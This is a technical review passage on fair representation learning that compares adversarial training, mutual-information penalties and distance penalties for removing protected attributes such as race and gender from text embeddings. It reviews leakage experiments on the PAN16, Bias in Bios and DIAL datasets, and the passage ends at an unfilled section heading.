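# Kernel and mutual-information penalties compared with adversarial training for removing protected attributes from text embeddings

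## What it means for an embedding not to reveal a protected attribute

A text embedding is a list of numbers, usually a few hundred, that a neural network called an encoder computes from a piece of text. The encoder learns to give texts with similar meanings similar embeddings. A much simpler program can then use the embedding instead of the words, for example to separate favourable from unfavourable reviews or to match a biography to a profession. Embeddings are widely used because one encoder can serve many such tasks.

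The same numbers also contain information that the task does not require. People of different ages, genders and backgrounds write differently, and others write about them differently. An embedding therefore often reveals a protected attribute, a property such as race, gender or age that a decision should not depend on. Research on removing this information is called fair representation learning or concept erasure.

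Such attributes are easy to recover. In *Hidden Signals in Language*, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) converted more than a million Reddit comments into embeddings with MiniLM, a small public encoder, and trained logistic regressions and decision trees to predict what the commenters had stated about themselves. They compared the classifiers' F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1, with the scores from always guessing the most common value. The average gain was about 0.25 for both gender and living in the United States, and 0.24 for being under 25. These averages are somewhat inflated because Agarwalla and Sayer first searched for forums and traits that looked promising. A forum's topic was a poor guide to what its comments revealed. Gender was not especially easy to predict from forums on feminism, while forums on personal finance were among the most revealing.

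Throughout, X is the text, Z its embedding, S the protected attribute, and Y the target-task label that the embedding is meant to help predict. S takes the values 0 and 1 unless stated otherwise, and P0 and P1 are the distributions of Z when S = 0 and S = 1.

### Why leaving the attribute out does not work

Withholding the protected attribute S from a classifier may not be enough, because other features can correlate with S strongly enough to substitute for it. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, call the approach naive for this reason. Text contains many such features, including vocabulary, spelling, hobbies and the name of a college.

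The best evidence comes from *Bias in Bios*, in which De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers to predict a person's profession from an online biography, once with the full text and once after deleting the first name and words such as "she", "his" and "mr". The deletion hardly changed overall accuracy and reduced the differences between the genders, but substantial differences remained. The larger the share of women in a profession, the more reliably the classifiers still tended to recognise women relative to men. The correlation between that advantage and the share of women fell only from 0.86 to 0.71 with word embeddings, and from 0.82 to 0.74 with a recurrent neural network. De-Arteaga and colleagues compare the deletion to a blind orchestra audition, where a curtain hides the candidate but the jury can still hear the candidate's shoes.

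Medical text can also reveal race while rarely mentioning it. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) reports that a simple classifier using word frequencies predicted race from such machine-written clinical summaries at better than chance. The likely clues are other illnesses, medications and social history. The intervention has to act on the embedding itself because no list of forbidden words covers these clues, and many of them matter for the medical task.

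### The loss that the three approaches share

Three families of methods train the encoder to suppress S. Colombo, Staerman and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Disentangled Textual Representations via Statistical Measures of Similarity*, write all of them as a single loss, which training makes as small as possible:

loss = CE(C(Z), Y) + λ · R(Z, S)

The first term is the task loss. C is the task classifier and CE is cross-entropy, which is large when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. R is a penalty that should grow with the dependence between Z and S. The penalty weight λ sets how much removing S counts against success on the task: at λ = 0 the encoder ignores S, and at very large λ it may give up on Y. The approaches differ only in R:

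- In adversarial training, R(Z,S) = −CE(A(Z), S), where the adversary A is a second classifier that learns to predict S from Z. The adversary lowers its cross-entropy as far as it can, and the encoder tries to raise it.
- Information penalties set R to an estimate of the mutual information I(Z;S), which measures how much knowing Z reduces uncertainty about S and is zero exactly when the two are independent. Its true value depends on densities that nobody knows, so the estimate usually comes from an auxiliary network.
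- Distance penalties set R to a distance between P0 and P1. The main one here is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which a fixed formula computes from samples of the two groups. A related kernel measure, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), also handles attributes with many values or continuous ones.

An adversary or auxiliary network has its own parameters, which go out of date whenever the encoder changes. Training therefore needs an inner loop to keep updating them, with its own learning rate and number of steps to tune. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) has no trainable parameters, so it doesn't need this loop.

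A low value of R at the end of training does not show that S has been removed, because the encoder was trained to minimize R. Elazar and Goldberg therefore distinguish between two classifiers, the adversary and the attacker. The adversary is trained together with the encoder, which is trained to make the adversary's predictions fail. The attacker is a new classifier trained after the encoder is frozen, with access to the embeddings but not to the encoder or the text. Leakage is the attacker's accuracy in predicting S on unseen examples, compared with chance level, the accuracy of always guessing the most common value. Elazar and Goldberg found that attackers scored well above chance on encoders whose adversaries had dropped to chance.

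A protected attribute S is guarded if no attacker can predict it from the embedding Z better than chance. No experiment could verify this for every possible attacker, so later work defines guarding relative to a stated class of attackers. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) formalizes this for a fixed class of predictors and a fixed class of loss functions. Z guards S if, for every loss function in the class, no predictor in the class achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction. An embedding can therefore guard gender against linear classifiers but still leak it to a small neural network.

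### Equal means, equal distributions, and equality within each task label

An embedding can have the same mean in both groups and still reveal the group exactly. Suppose the embedding is a single number z, which is −1 or +1 with equal probability in group 0 and always 0 in group 1. Both groups have mean 0, but an attacker can identify the group every time from the absolute value of z, which is 1 in group 0 and 0 in group 1.

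The weakest goal is for both groups to have the same average embedding, E[Z | S=0] = E[Z | S=1]. Belrose and colleagues proved that this condition is equivalent to guarding S against linear predictors, meaning that no linear predictor of S from Z beats the best constant prediction under any convex loss, including the cross-entropy of logistic regression. Equal means are sufficient because, by Jensen's inequality, the average convex loss within a group is at least the loss at that group's average score. For a linear predictor, that average score is the score at the group's average embedding. If the groups share an average embedding, they also share an average score, and predicting that score for everyone does at least as well as the linear predictor. Equal means are also necessary, because if the means differ, adding a small weight along their difference to the best constant predictor lowers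 the cross-entropy.

The theorem covers only convex losses, and accuracy is not convex. In the small example, the linear rule "group 0 if z is above 0.5, otherwise group 1" correctly classifies all of group 1 and half of group 0, which gives 75% accuracy if the groups are the same size. A logistic regression fitted to the same data would not produce this rule, because its best solution gives z zero weight and everyone a probability of one half. Equal means therefore guarantee protection only against linear attackers trained on a convex loss, which is the usual kind. The guarantee holds only for the data on which the means were equalised, since the sample means will differ slightly on new data.

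**Equal distributions.** An embedding stops every attacker, linear or nonlinear, only if P0 = P1, meaning that Z is independent of S. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, describe this as a much stronger constraint than matching means. The small example violates it completely because P0 and P1 have no point in common. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, also take independence as the goal and argue that earlier methods, including ones designed for nonlinear attackers, fall short of it. All three penalties are meant in principle to produce independence, but how close they come depends on what the adversary, the estimator or the kernel can detect.

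**Equal distributions within each task label.** Even if the embedding Z is independent of the protected attribute S, someone who also knows the task label Y may be able to infer S, because the groups can still differ among people with the same label. Preventing this requires Z to be independent of S given Y. If the label is profession, the embeddings of male and female nurses must have the same distribution, and likewise for every other profession.

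Neither form of independence implies the other. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample. Let Y and S be independent fair coin flips, and let Z be 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree. Z alone does not help predict S, because it is 1 half the time for either value of S. But Z and Y together determine S exactly.

When Y and S are associated the two goals conflict outright. Write b0 and b1 for the base rates, the shares of the two groups with Y = 1, and Q1 and Q0 for the distributions of Z among texts with Y = 1 and Y = 0. If Z is independent of S within each label, then each group is a mixture of the same two distributions in different proportions, and subtracting one mixture from the other gives

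P1 − P0 = (b1 − b0) · (Q1 − Q0)

The right side is zero only if the base rates are equal or Z carries no information about Y. When the base rates differ, an embedding that is useful for the task can meet either goal but not both. He et al. prove a linear counterpart in this case, showing that group means cannot be equal both overall and within each label if the average embedding differs between labels.

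Their medical case, which uses embeddings of chest X-rays instead of text, shows how this can mislead an audit. The task is to detect a collapsed lung while hiding whether the patient has a chest tube. About 88% of the images with a tube show a collapsed lung, against 11% of the others. After He and colleagues equalised the overall means, the embeddings could still be used to detect tubes among patients with the same diagnosis. An audit could miss this because an attacker with only the embedding did worse at finding tubes than someone who knew only the diagnosis.

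The right goal depends on what the embedding is for. If the association between Y and S is itself the injustice, overall independence removes it. If the label is legitimate, equality within labels has the advantage that a perfect classifier satisfies it. Zhao and colleagues (2019) note in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* that requiring equal rates of positive predictions rules out a perfect classifier when base rates differ between groups. Zhao and Gordon (2019) examine the resulting loss of accuracy in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*.

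### How well the best attacker can do

The distance between P0 and P1 that matters most for attackers is the total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any one event:

TV = max over events A of |P1(A) − P0(A)|

An attacker amounts to choosing an event. Let A be the set of embeddings for which it predicts group 1. If the groups are of equal size, half of all cases come from group 1, and the attacker is right on a share P1(A) of them; on the other half it is right on a share 1 − P0(A). Its accuracy is

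½ · P1(A) + ½ · (1 − P0(A)) = ½ + ½ · (P1(A) − P0(A))

The best choice of A makes the last bracket equal to TV, so the best attacker scores 1/2 + TV/2. Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021) use this bound in *Fair Normalizing Flows* and identify the attacker that reaches it, which predicts the group with the higher density at each z. In the small example, A is the single point 0, which has probability 1 in group 1 and 0 in group 0, so TV is 1 and the best attacker scores 100%. The earlier linear rule corresponds to the event "z is at most 0.5", which has probability 1 in group 1 and ½ in group 0, so the formula gives 75%, the rule's accuracy. When the groups differ in size, the same bound holds for the average of the two groups' accuracies.

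A real attacker is a single classifier trained on a finite sample, with one architecture and no access to the densities, so its accuracy gives only a lower bound on what the best attacker could do. Apart from sampling error, 60% accuracy implies that TV is at least 2 × 0.60 − 1 = 0.2, while 50% accuracy implies only that TV is at least 0, which is always true. High leakage is therefore firm evidence against an embedding, but low leakage is evidence in its favour only to the extent that the attacker was strong. Balunović and colleagues point out that adversarial training has the same weakness, because it reduces a lower bound on the distance. Their own method avoids this by using invertible encoders for which the densities can be calculated, but they developed it for tabular data such as loan records, and its guarantee depends on how accurately the input densities are estimated.

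### Two measures of unfair decisions

Leakage describes what someone could learn about the protected attribute from an embedding. The harm to people comes from decisions, which the literature mostly evaluates using two gaps between the groups. Ŷ denotes the classifier's prediction.

The demographic parity gap, |P(Ŷ=1 | S=0) − P(Ŷ=1 | S=1)|, is the difference between the two groups in how often a classifier makes a positive prediction. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras et al., 2018) shows that this gap never exceeds the total variation distance between the groups' embedding distributions. That distance is the largest difference between the groups in the probability of any set of embeddings, and the embeddings that receive a positive prediction are one such set. If Z and S are independent, the distance is zero, so the gap is zero for every classifier built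 on Z.

The true-positive-rate gap compares only people who belong to the class in question. For a profession y, it is P(Ŷ=y | S=1, Y=y) − P(Ŷ=y | S=0, Y=y). For surgeons, this is the share of female surgeons the classifier recognises minus the share of male surgeons it recognises. De-Arteaga and colleagues chose this measure because it shows how a classifier can worsen an existing imbalance. If a profession is 20% female and the classifier recognises 60% of the women and 80% of the men, women make up only about 16% of the people it correctly identifies. A recruiter who relies on it therefore sees a smaller proportion of women than the profession contains. A stricter criterion, equalized odds, requires both groups to have equal prediction rates within every value of the true label.

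Independence does not control the true-positive-rate gap, even when the data are perfectly balanced. Suppose half of each group has Y = 1. In group 0, the classifier predicts 1 for 90% of examples with Y = 1 and 10% of those with Y = 0; in group 1, the figures are 60% and 40%. Both groups receive the prediction 1 half the time. If the embedding contains only that prediction, it is independent of S, but the true-positive-rate gap is still 30 points. In their appendix, Elazar and Goldberg claim instead that a guarded attribute guarantees equalized odds on balanced data. They correctly show that the prediction rates for Y = 0 and Y = 1 have the same sum in both groups, but then conclude that each rate must be the same, which does not follow. Reliably reducing this gap requires equality within labels.

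### The test data and what their labels mean

Most of the measurements on text come from three collections.

PAN16 contains tweets by 436 Twitter users, up to 1,000 from each, with labels for gender and for age (18 to 34, or 35 and over). Annotators took gender from the name and photograph on each user's LinkedIn profile, and age from a published birth date or the year the person began a degree. Elazar and Goldberg drew 160,000 training tweets and 10,000 development tweets from PAN16. Their task is to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user, after the mention has been deleted. The labels at least describe the individual, but there are so few individuals that an attacker may partly be learning the habits of particular writers.

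Bias in Bios, the dataset used in the experiment with deleted pronouns, has 397,340 English biographies from a public crawl of the web. The task is to predict which of 28 professions a person holds from their biography without its first sentence, which states the profession. The classes are very uneven, from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers. The gender labels come from the pronouns in the text, so they are binary, and probably self-chosen where people wrote their own biographies. The original file is no longer public, and recent work such as Saillenfest and Lemberger's uses a version with 399,423 biographies. Gender and profession are strongly associated in this dataset, so independence and equality within labels conflict.

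DIAL, the third collection, supplies most of the results on race. It covers the mention task and a sentiment task. Elazar and Goldberg took the sentiment labels from happy or sad emojis, which they then removed from the tweets. They used 166,000 tweets for training and 10,000 for development. In both DIAL and PAN16 they balanced task label and attribute jointly, so base rates are equal and chance accuracy is 50%. They also built skewed versions, in which one group supplies 80% of one task class and 20% of the other. On skewed data, an attacker could reach 80% accuracy from an embedding that encoded only the task label, so they trained and tested the attacker on balanced data for these versions too.

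The race labels in DIAL need more caution than the others. In *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) began with 59.2 million geolocated tweets from 2.8 million American users. For each user, they averaged the racial composition of the census areas, typically of 600 to 3,000 people, from which the tweets came. They call this average a "rough proxy" for the user's likely demographics. They then used a statistical model to combine the averages with the words of the tweets and find language typical of mostly Black or mostly white areas. Spellings such as "iont" for "I don't" were about 930 times as probable in the language of mostly Black areas as in the rest. Elazar and Goldberg kept only tweets to which the model assigned a group with more than 80% confidence, and treated African-American English and Standard American English as proxies for Black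 and white authors.

Nobody in this chain asked the Twitter users about their race. Blodgett and colleagues stress that not all African-Americans speak African-American English and that not all its speakers are African-American. The label also depends partly on the words the encoder reads, and the confidence threshold discards ambiguous cases, so S is unusually easy to predict on DIAL. Elazar and Goldberg acknowledge this by calling it an extreme case. Leakage measured there probably overstates how well an attacker could infer the race of an average Twitter user. However, an encoder that passes the test has only hidden a dialect. A Black user who writes Standard American English would mostly be labeled white or be missing from these data, so the test cannot show whether the embedding reveals that person's race through other cues, such as names, places or topics.

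## Adversarial training and the information it leaves behind

The usual way to train an encoder against an adversary came from image recognition. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, wanted to train a network on one kind of picture, such as computer-generated house numbers, and use it on another, such as street photographs. They trained it to produce features that did not reveal which kind each picture was. Hiding a person's group is the same problem, with groups of people in place of kinds of picture.

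### The objective and the gradient-reversal layer

Write L_Y for the task loss, CE(C(Z), Y), and L_S for the adversary's cross-entropy, CE(A(Z), S). Training looks for a solution to

min over the encoder and C, max over A: L_Y − λ · L_S

Because of the minus sign, maximising this over A means minimising L_S, while the encoder lowers L_Y and raises L_S.

This objective would be sound if the adversary were always optimal. Roy and Boddeti (2019), in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, prove that for a fixed encoder the optimal adversary outputs the true probability of each group given Z. Its cross-entropy is at most the entropy of S, which is log 2, or about 0.69, for two groups of equal size. It reaches that maximum only if Z and S are independent. By the same result, the adversary's loss gives a bound on the mutual information between Z and S.

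In practice, all three networks change a little at each step. With learning rate η and E for the encoder's parameters, the updates are

C ← C − η · ∂L_Y/∂C

A ← A − η · ∂L_S/∂A

E ← E − η · (∂L_Y/∂E − λ · ∂L_S/∂E)

Only the minus sign in the last line differs from ordinary training. Ganin and Lempitsky produce it with a gradient-reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary, which works as follows:

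1. The encoder turns a batch of texts into embeddings. The reversal layer passes them to the adversary unchanged, and the program computes both losses.
2. The gradient of L_S flows back through the adversary in the normal way, so the adversary's update improves its predictions.
3. The reversal layer multiplies the gradient by −λ before it reaches the encoder.
4. The encoder adds this to the gradient of the task loss and takes an ordinary descent step. Because of the flipped sign, the adversary's part of that step raises L_S.

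Suppose the embedding is a single number z and the adversary gives group 1 the probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−wz)), with w positive. For a text from group 1, the gradient of the adversary's loss L_S with respect to z is −(1 − p)w. Gradient descent on L_S would raise z and make the group easier to recognise. The reversal layer multiplies the gradient by −λ, so the encoder receives λ(1 − p)w and lowers z towards the values that the adversary associates with group 0.

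The gradient from an untrained adversary is mostly noise, so Ganin and Lempitsky raised λ gradually from 0 to 1 during training. Implementations differ in where they put λ. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) uses gradient reversal to hide gender from a model that scores job applicants. Its reversal layer multiplies the gradient by −1, and λ multiplies the adversary's loss, L_S. A small λ therefore shrinks the adversary's own gradient too, so the adversary learns more slowly under plain gradient descent.

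### Elazar and Goldberg's experiments of 2018

The first results on text looked good. Li, Baldwin and Cohn (2018), in *Towards Robust and Privacy-preserving Text Representations*, trained a network to predict the star rating of online reviews while hiding the reviewer's age, sex or country. The network predicted ratings as accurately as before, while accuracy in predicting the reviewer's country fell from 53.4% to 22.1% (chance level 20%) and sex from 66.9% to 62.9% (chance level 62.3%). Age was harder to hide, falling from 65.3% to 61.1% (chance level 57.8%). But as Elazar and Goldberg pointed out, these figures came from the adversaries used in training. Li and colleagues did not train a new attacker on the finished encoder.

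Elazar and Goldberg trained their system from scratch on tweets, and it was small by later standards. Its encoder was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a text word by word and updates a running summary. The final summary, 300 numbers long, served as the embedding. The task classifier, the adversary and the attacker each had one hidden layer of 300 units.

An encoder trained only for sentiment let an attacker predict race with 64.5% accuracy, although the data were balanced and race did not help predict sentiment. A classifier trained directly on the tweets to predict race reached 83.9%, so the encoder had discarded some of the information even without adversarial training.

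With an adversary, the training curves suggested complete success. The adversary's accuracy dropped to about 50% and stayed there. After 50 passes through the data it stood at 49.0%, but a new attacker with the same architecture, trained and tested on the same tweets, reached 56.0%. With 10,000 test tweets the standard error is about half a percentage point, so chance cannot explain the difference. Leakage persisted in the other settings too:

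| Attribute and task | Leakage, no defence | Leakage, with adversary | Task accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, sentiment | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Race, mention | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Gender, mention | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Age, mention | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

The defence removed more than half of the excess over chance for race on the sentiment task, but only about a sixth for gender.

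Overfitting was one possible explanation, since the encoder might have removed race from its training tweets but not from others. Elazar and Goldberg tested this by training attackers on 90% of the encoder's own training data and testing them on the remaining 10%. The attackers scored between 58.1% and 64.3%, so the information was still present even in the encoder's training data. On 166,000 tweets that the encoder had never processed, leakage of race on the sentiment task was 59.7%, higher than the original 56.0%.

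Elazar and Goldberg then tried to strengthen the adversary by giving it up to 8,000 hidden units, raising λ from 1 to as much as 5, and training the encoder against several adversaries with different random starting weights. The table gives the lowest leakage from each approach. Because these are the best results from several settings, they slightly overstate how well the methods work.

| Adversary | Race, sentiment | Gender, mention | Age, mention |
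|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 56.0% | 58.5% | 57.3% |
| More hidden units | 56.2% | 55.4% | 54.3% |
| Higher λ | 57.3% | 54.9% | 53.2% |
| Five adversaries | 54.8% | 54.1% | 55.7% |

No setting worked best in every case, and strengthening the adversary sometimes made results worse. An adversary with 5,000 hidden units left age leakage at 60.2%, higher than with no adversary. At λ = 5, the sentiment classifier's accuracy never rose above 50%. With five adversaries, the classifier stayed at chance for five epochs before it began to learn, and with ten it never learned. On the skewed data, where sentiment and race are associated, five adversaries reduced leakage from 73.5% to 58.6%, but sentiment accuracy fell from 79.5% to 71.5%.

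To locate the remaining information, Elazar and Goldberg swapped the word vectors and LSTMs between a leaky encoder and a well-defended one. Leaky word vectors with a defended LSTM gave 59.3% leakage, while defended word vectors with a leaky LSTM gave 67.8%. Most of the leakage therefore came from how the LSTM combined words. The word vectors also contributed, because tweets that nearly every attacker classified correctly contained rarer words than tweets on which the attackers were split. Elazar and Goldberg suggest that rare words appear too seldom in training for the adversary to remove the protected information from their vectors.

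### Whether the leakage carries over to other writers

Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, questioned what the attackers had learned. They repeated the gender and age experiments on PAN16, this time testing on authors who did not appear in the training data, and then applied the same attackers to other collections. They report that the attackers generalised poorly to new samples of tweets and to other kinds of text.

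For gender, an attacker on the adversarially trained encoder scored 52.6% on tweets by 100 new people, which was not significantly above chance, and 50.7% on a further set of tweets. On hotel reviews and social media posts, the scores for gender and age were near or below 50%. Age on blogs was an exception, at 55.1%. Attackers on the undefended encoder hardly transferred either. One identified gender correctly in 56.8% of PAN16 test tweets but in only 50.9% of tweets by the 100 new people. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the original attackers had relied on accidental patterns in one sample.

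Their numbers support a narrower conclusion. On new authors from within PAN16, attackers still scored 53.7% for gender and 53.5% for age after adversarial training, both significantly above chance. The original scores were 58.5% and 57.3%, but most of the difference comes from the replication, which found 3.9 and 2.6 points less leakage even on the original development tweets. Testing on new authors lowered the scores by only about another point. Moving to a different collection removed most of the attackers' remaining accuracy above chance. The significance tests also deserve some caution, because the 10,000 test tweets may come from only a few dozen people.

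Barrett and colleagues did not test the 59.7% figure, which concerns race in DIAL, a collection from millions of users. They examined only gender and age in PAN16. The two experiments also address different questions. The 59.7% figure shows that the leak extended beyond the tweets used to train the encoder. It doesn't show that an attacker trained on DIAL could recognise race in another collection, because the new tweets came from the same source and their race labels came from the same statistical model of dialect. Elazar and Goldberg do not say whether they retrained the attacker on some of the new tweets.

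Poor transfer is also not evidence that an embedding is safe. Barrett and colleagues trained every attacker on PAN16, so the attackers' failure on hotel reviews shows that the rules they learned do not apply there. An attacker trained on labelled hotel reviews might find a different rule. Barrett and colleagues call their results "orthogonal" to the 2018 paper's main claim, that adversarial training does not always remove bias. Still, the gender and age figures are weak evidence about people outside PAN16, while the race figures remain good evidence about dialect in DIAL. A better audit would keep each author's texts together when splitting the data, and would repeat the test on a second collection with an attacker trained on that collection.

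### An adversary that lags behind the encoder

The adversary that scored 49.0% and the attacker that scored 56.0% had the same architecture and data, so differences in capacity cannot explain the gap. The attacker most likely did better because it learned from a fixed encoder, while the adversary learned from one that was still changing. Ganin and Lempitsky had already noted that the adversary's loss measures the difference between groups only if the adversary is optimally trained, and that the embeddings keep changing throughout training.

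A small example shows how misleading the adversary's score can become. Suppose the encoder places every text from group 1 at d and every text from group 0 at −d, and can change only d. The adversary predicts group 1 when wz is positive, and can change only w. Its loss is log(1 + exp(−wd)). With λ = 1, each step changes the two numbers as follows:

w ← w + ηk · d

d ← d − ηk · w, where k = 1/(1 + exp(wd))

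The point (w, d) always moves at right angles to the line from (0, 0). With very small steps it circles forever, and with larger ones it spirals outwards. The adversary is right about every text when w and d have the same sign, and wrong about every text when their signs differ. On a small circle, the adversary spends about half the time in each state, so its accuracy averages about 50%. Yet a new attacker could reach 100% accuracy at almost any moment, because the groups coincide only when d passes through zero.

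Roy and Boddeti observed similar cycling in a linear model with three weights. This is an extreme case, because real encoders have many more parameters and a task that limits their movement, but it shows that an adversary can perform at chance while the representation still leaks the protected attribute completely.

The obvious remedy is to train the adversary more between encoder updates. In *Learning Anonymized Representations with Adversarial Neural Networks*, Feutry, Piantanida and colleagues (2018) alternated between training the classifiers for several passes and training the encoder. On images of handwritten digits, where the aim was to hide the writer's identity, this gave a better trade-off than updating everything at once. Simultaneous training tended to produce either little anonymity or few useful features, and which of these happened was partly random. Alternation takes more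 computation and still doesn't guarantee that the adversary is close to optimal when the encoder is updated.

### Information outside the adversary's class of functions

Even a fully trained adversary can detect only the patterns that its architecture can express. For example, if the groups have the same average embedding, the best logistic regression gives the embedding zero weight. A linear adversary then provides no gradient to the encoder, even when a nonlinear attacker could identify the group every time.

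In *Shielded Representations*, Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023) tested RLACE, a post-hoc method that plays a minimax game against linear predictors, on word vectors that initially revealed each word's gender association perfectly. Afterwards, a linear attacker scored 53.8%, but a nonlinear one still scored 92.5%. A larger adversary narrows this gap in principle, but the experiments with 8,000 hidden units suggest that the benefit is unreliable, probably because a larger adversary can be harder to keep up to date.

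### A reward for confident mistakes

Independence requires that an adversary cannot tell the groups apart, but the encoder's objective rewards a high adversary cross-entropy, which has no upper limit. With two groups, an adversary that gives each a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, while one that gives the true group a probability of 1% has a loss of 4.6. The encoder can therefore improve its objective by moving embeddings until the adversary is confidently wrong. But an adversary that is always wrong about a binary attribute reveals it completely, since anyone can reverse its answers. For the same reason, Elazar and Goldberg count scores below 50% as leakage. At λ = 2, one of their attackers predicting gender scored 42.8%, which is as informative as 57.2%.

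The best adversary for a given encoder could not be confidently wrong in this way, because it could do better by predicting the base rates. This failure therefore happens only when the adversary lags behind the encoder, and it worsens the lag by pushing embeddings past the point where the groups overlap.

Iskander and colleagues point out a related defect in the gradient, which almost vanishes for the examples that reveal the attribute most clearly. If the adversary assigns probability p to a text's true group, the gradient on the embedding is proportional to 1 − p. This factor is 0.01 at p = 0.99, 0.5 at p = 0.5, and 0.99 at p = 0.01, where the adversary is already wrong. Iskander and colleagues' own post-hoc method replaces cross-entropy with ½(log p − log(1 − p))², which is smallest at p = 0.5 and pushes hardest on the most revealing examples.

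Other repairs change the encoder's training objective. Feutry and colleagues penalise the absolute difference between the adversary's loss and the loss its predictions would have if the labels were random, so making the adversary worse than guessing doesn't reduce the penalty. Roy and Boddeti instead maximise the entropy of the adversary's predictions, which is highest when all groups have equal probability. Unlike cross-entropy, entropy also depends on how the adversary divides probability among the incorrect groups. If the first of three groups is correct, predictions of (0.33, 0.17, 0.50) and (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) have the same cross-entropy, but only the second is uninformative.

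In a small synthetic test, Roy and Boddeti's change reduced a new attacker's accuracy from 70% to 63%. On face photographs, it reduced accuracy in predicting the direction of the light, out of five possible directions, from 57% to 40%. Some information still leaked in both cases. An adversary's predictions can be uncertain because the adversary is out of date, and maximising their entropy does not correct that.

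### Diverse adversaries and adversarial scrubbing

Using several adversaries helps only if they learn different features. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, argue that random starting weights do not ensure this, because the adversaries still tend to learn similar features and then act like a single adversary. They added a penalty on the overlap between each pair of adversaries' hidden features. The penalty is zero when the features are orthogonal.

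Han and colleagues tested this on the sentiment task in DIAL, with training data in which each sentiment class was 80% one group. The texts passed through DeepMoji, a frozen network trained to predict emojis on 1.2 billion tweets, and then through two trainable layers. They used a linear attacker on the last hidden layer and on the classifier's output. They also tried INLP, a post-hoc method that repeatedly trains a linear classifier for S and removes the direction it uses.

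| Method | Task accuracy | True-positive-rate gap | Leakage, hidden layer | Leakage, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 71.6% | 31.8 | 85.6% | 70.1% |
| One adversary | 74.3% | 13.0 | 84.3% | 61.5% |
| Three ordinary adversaries | 74.1% | 12.0 | 85.3% | 63.2% |
| Three diverse adversaries | 74.5% | 8.4 | 84.5% | 61.1% |
| INLP | 68.5% | 25.1 | 66.6% | 66.2% |

The diverse adversaries made the decisions much more equal and improved accuracy on the balanced test data, but race remained almost as easy to predict from the hidden layer as before. They are a better choice than INLP for someone who cares only about this classifier's decisions, but not for someone who plans to share the embeddings. Han and colleagues partly attribute the leakage to the frozen encoder. That can't be the whole explanation, because INLP removed far more information about race from frozen representations,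 although testing with a linear attacker favours INLP, which removes linear information.

Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification*, combined several of the repairs. They placed a small network called a scrubber after BERT, a pre-trained language model, and alternated between updating the adversary and everything else. The encoder and scrubber minimise

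L_Y − λ1 · H(A(Z)) + λ2 · δ

where H is the entropy of the adversary's predictions and δ is approximately the probability it gives to the true group. Unlike cross-entropy, δ has a limit, but it too is lowest when the adversary is confidently wrong. In eight of their nine settings Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues set λ2 to zero and relied on entropy alone.

They report that new attackers scored close to chance on BERT. They also prove that training can converge without leaking S, but the proof assumes that training converges and that the adversary achieves the best possible accuracy. An adversary that lags or has limited capacity violates these assumptions, so the evidence for the method is the attacker scores rather than the proof.

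Researchers have complained of instability throughout. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (2018) calls the method "hard to get right" and warns that poor settings make it diverge quickly. *BLIND* (2022) reports abandoning an early attempt because training was "highly unstable and impractical". Recent work still uses the basic mechanism. *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models* (2025) applies the same sign flip to RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* (2026), which deals with recorded speech, cites the 2018 results as a reason to check adversarially trained embeddings with independent attackers.

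## Mutual-information penalties that use a classifier of the attribute

An adversary's cross-entropy can be high because the embedding contains little information about the group, or only because the adversary is poor. Mutual information avoids this ambiguity because it depends only on the embeddings and the groups, so several methods replace the adversary's loss with an estimate of it. The methods below still need a classifier that predicts S from Z, so their estimates depend partly on how good that classifier is.

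### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of the protected attribute, H(S), measures how uncertain someone is about a person's group before seeing the embedding:

H(S) = −Σ p(s) · log p(s)

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Two groups of equal size have an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.693 nats. A 90/10 split has only 0.325 nats, because guessing the larger group is usually right. The conditional entropy H(S|Z) = −E[log p(S|Z)] is the average uncertainty that remains once the embedding is known, where p(s|z) is the true share of group s among texts with embedding z. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

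I(Z;S) = H(S) − H(S|Z)

The mutual information I(Z;S) also equals a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions p and q, KL(p‖q) is the average of log(p/q) over cases drawn from p, and it is zero if the distributions are the same and positive otherwise. For I(Z;S), p is the actual joint distribution of embeddings and groups, and q is the distribution they would have if they were independent. I(Z;S) is therefore zero if Z and S are independent and positive otherwise. A small value also limits how differently a classifier built on Z can treat the groups.

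For two groups of equal size, I(Z;S) lies between 0 and 0.693 nats. It reaches the maximum in the earlier example, where the embedding is −1 or +1 in group 0 and always 0 in group 1, because Z leaves no uncertainty about S. Mutual information is not proportional to the attacker's accuracy. If every embedding makes one of the groups 75% likely, the best attacker is 75% accurate, but the mutual information is only 0.131 nats. At 60% it is 0.020 nats, so a value close to zero can still mean noticeable leakage.

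### Adversarial training minimises a lower bound

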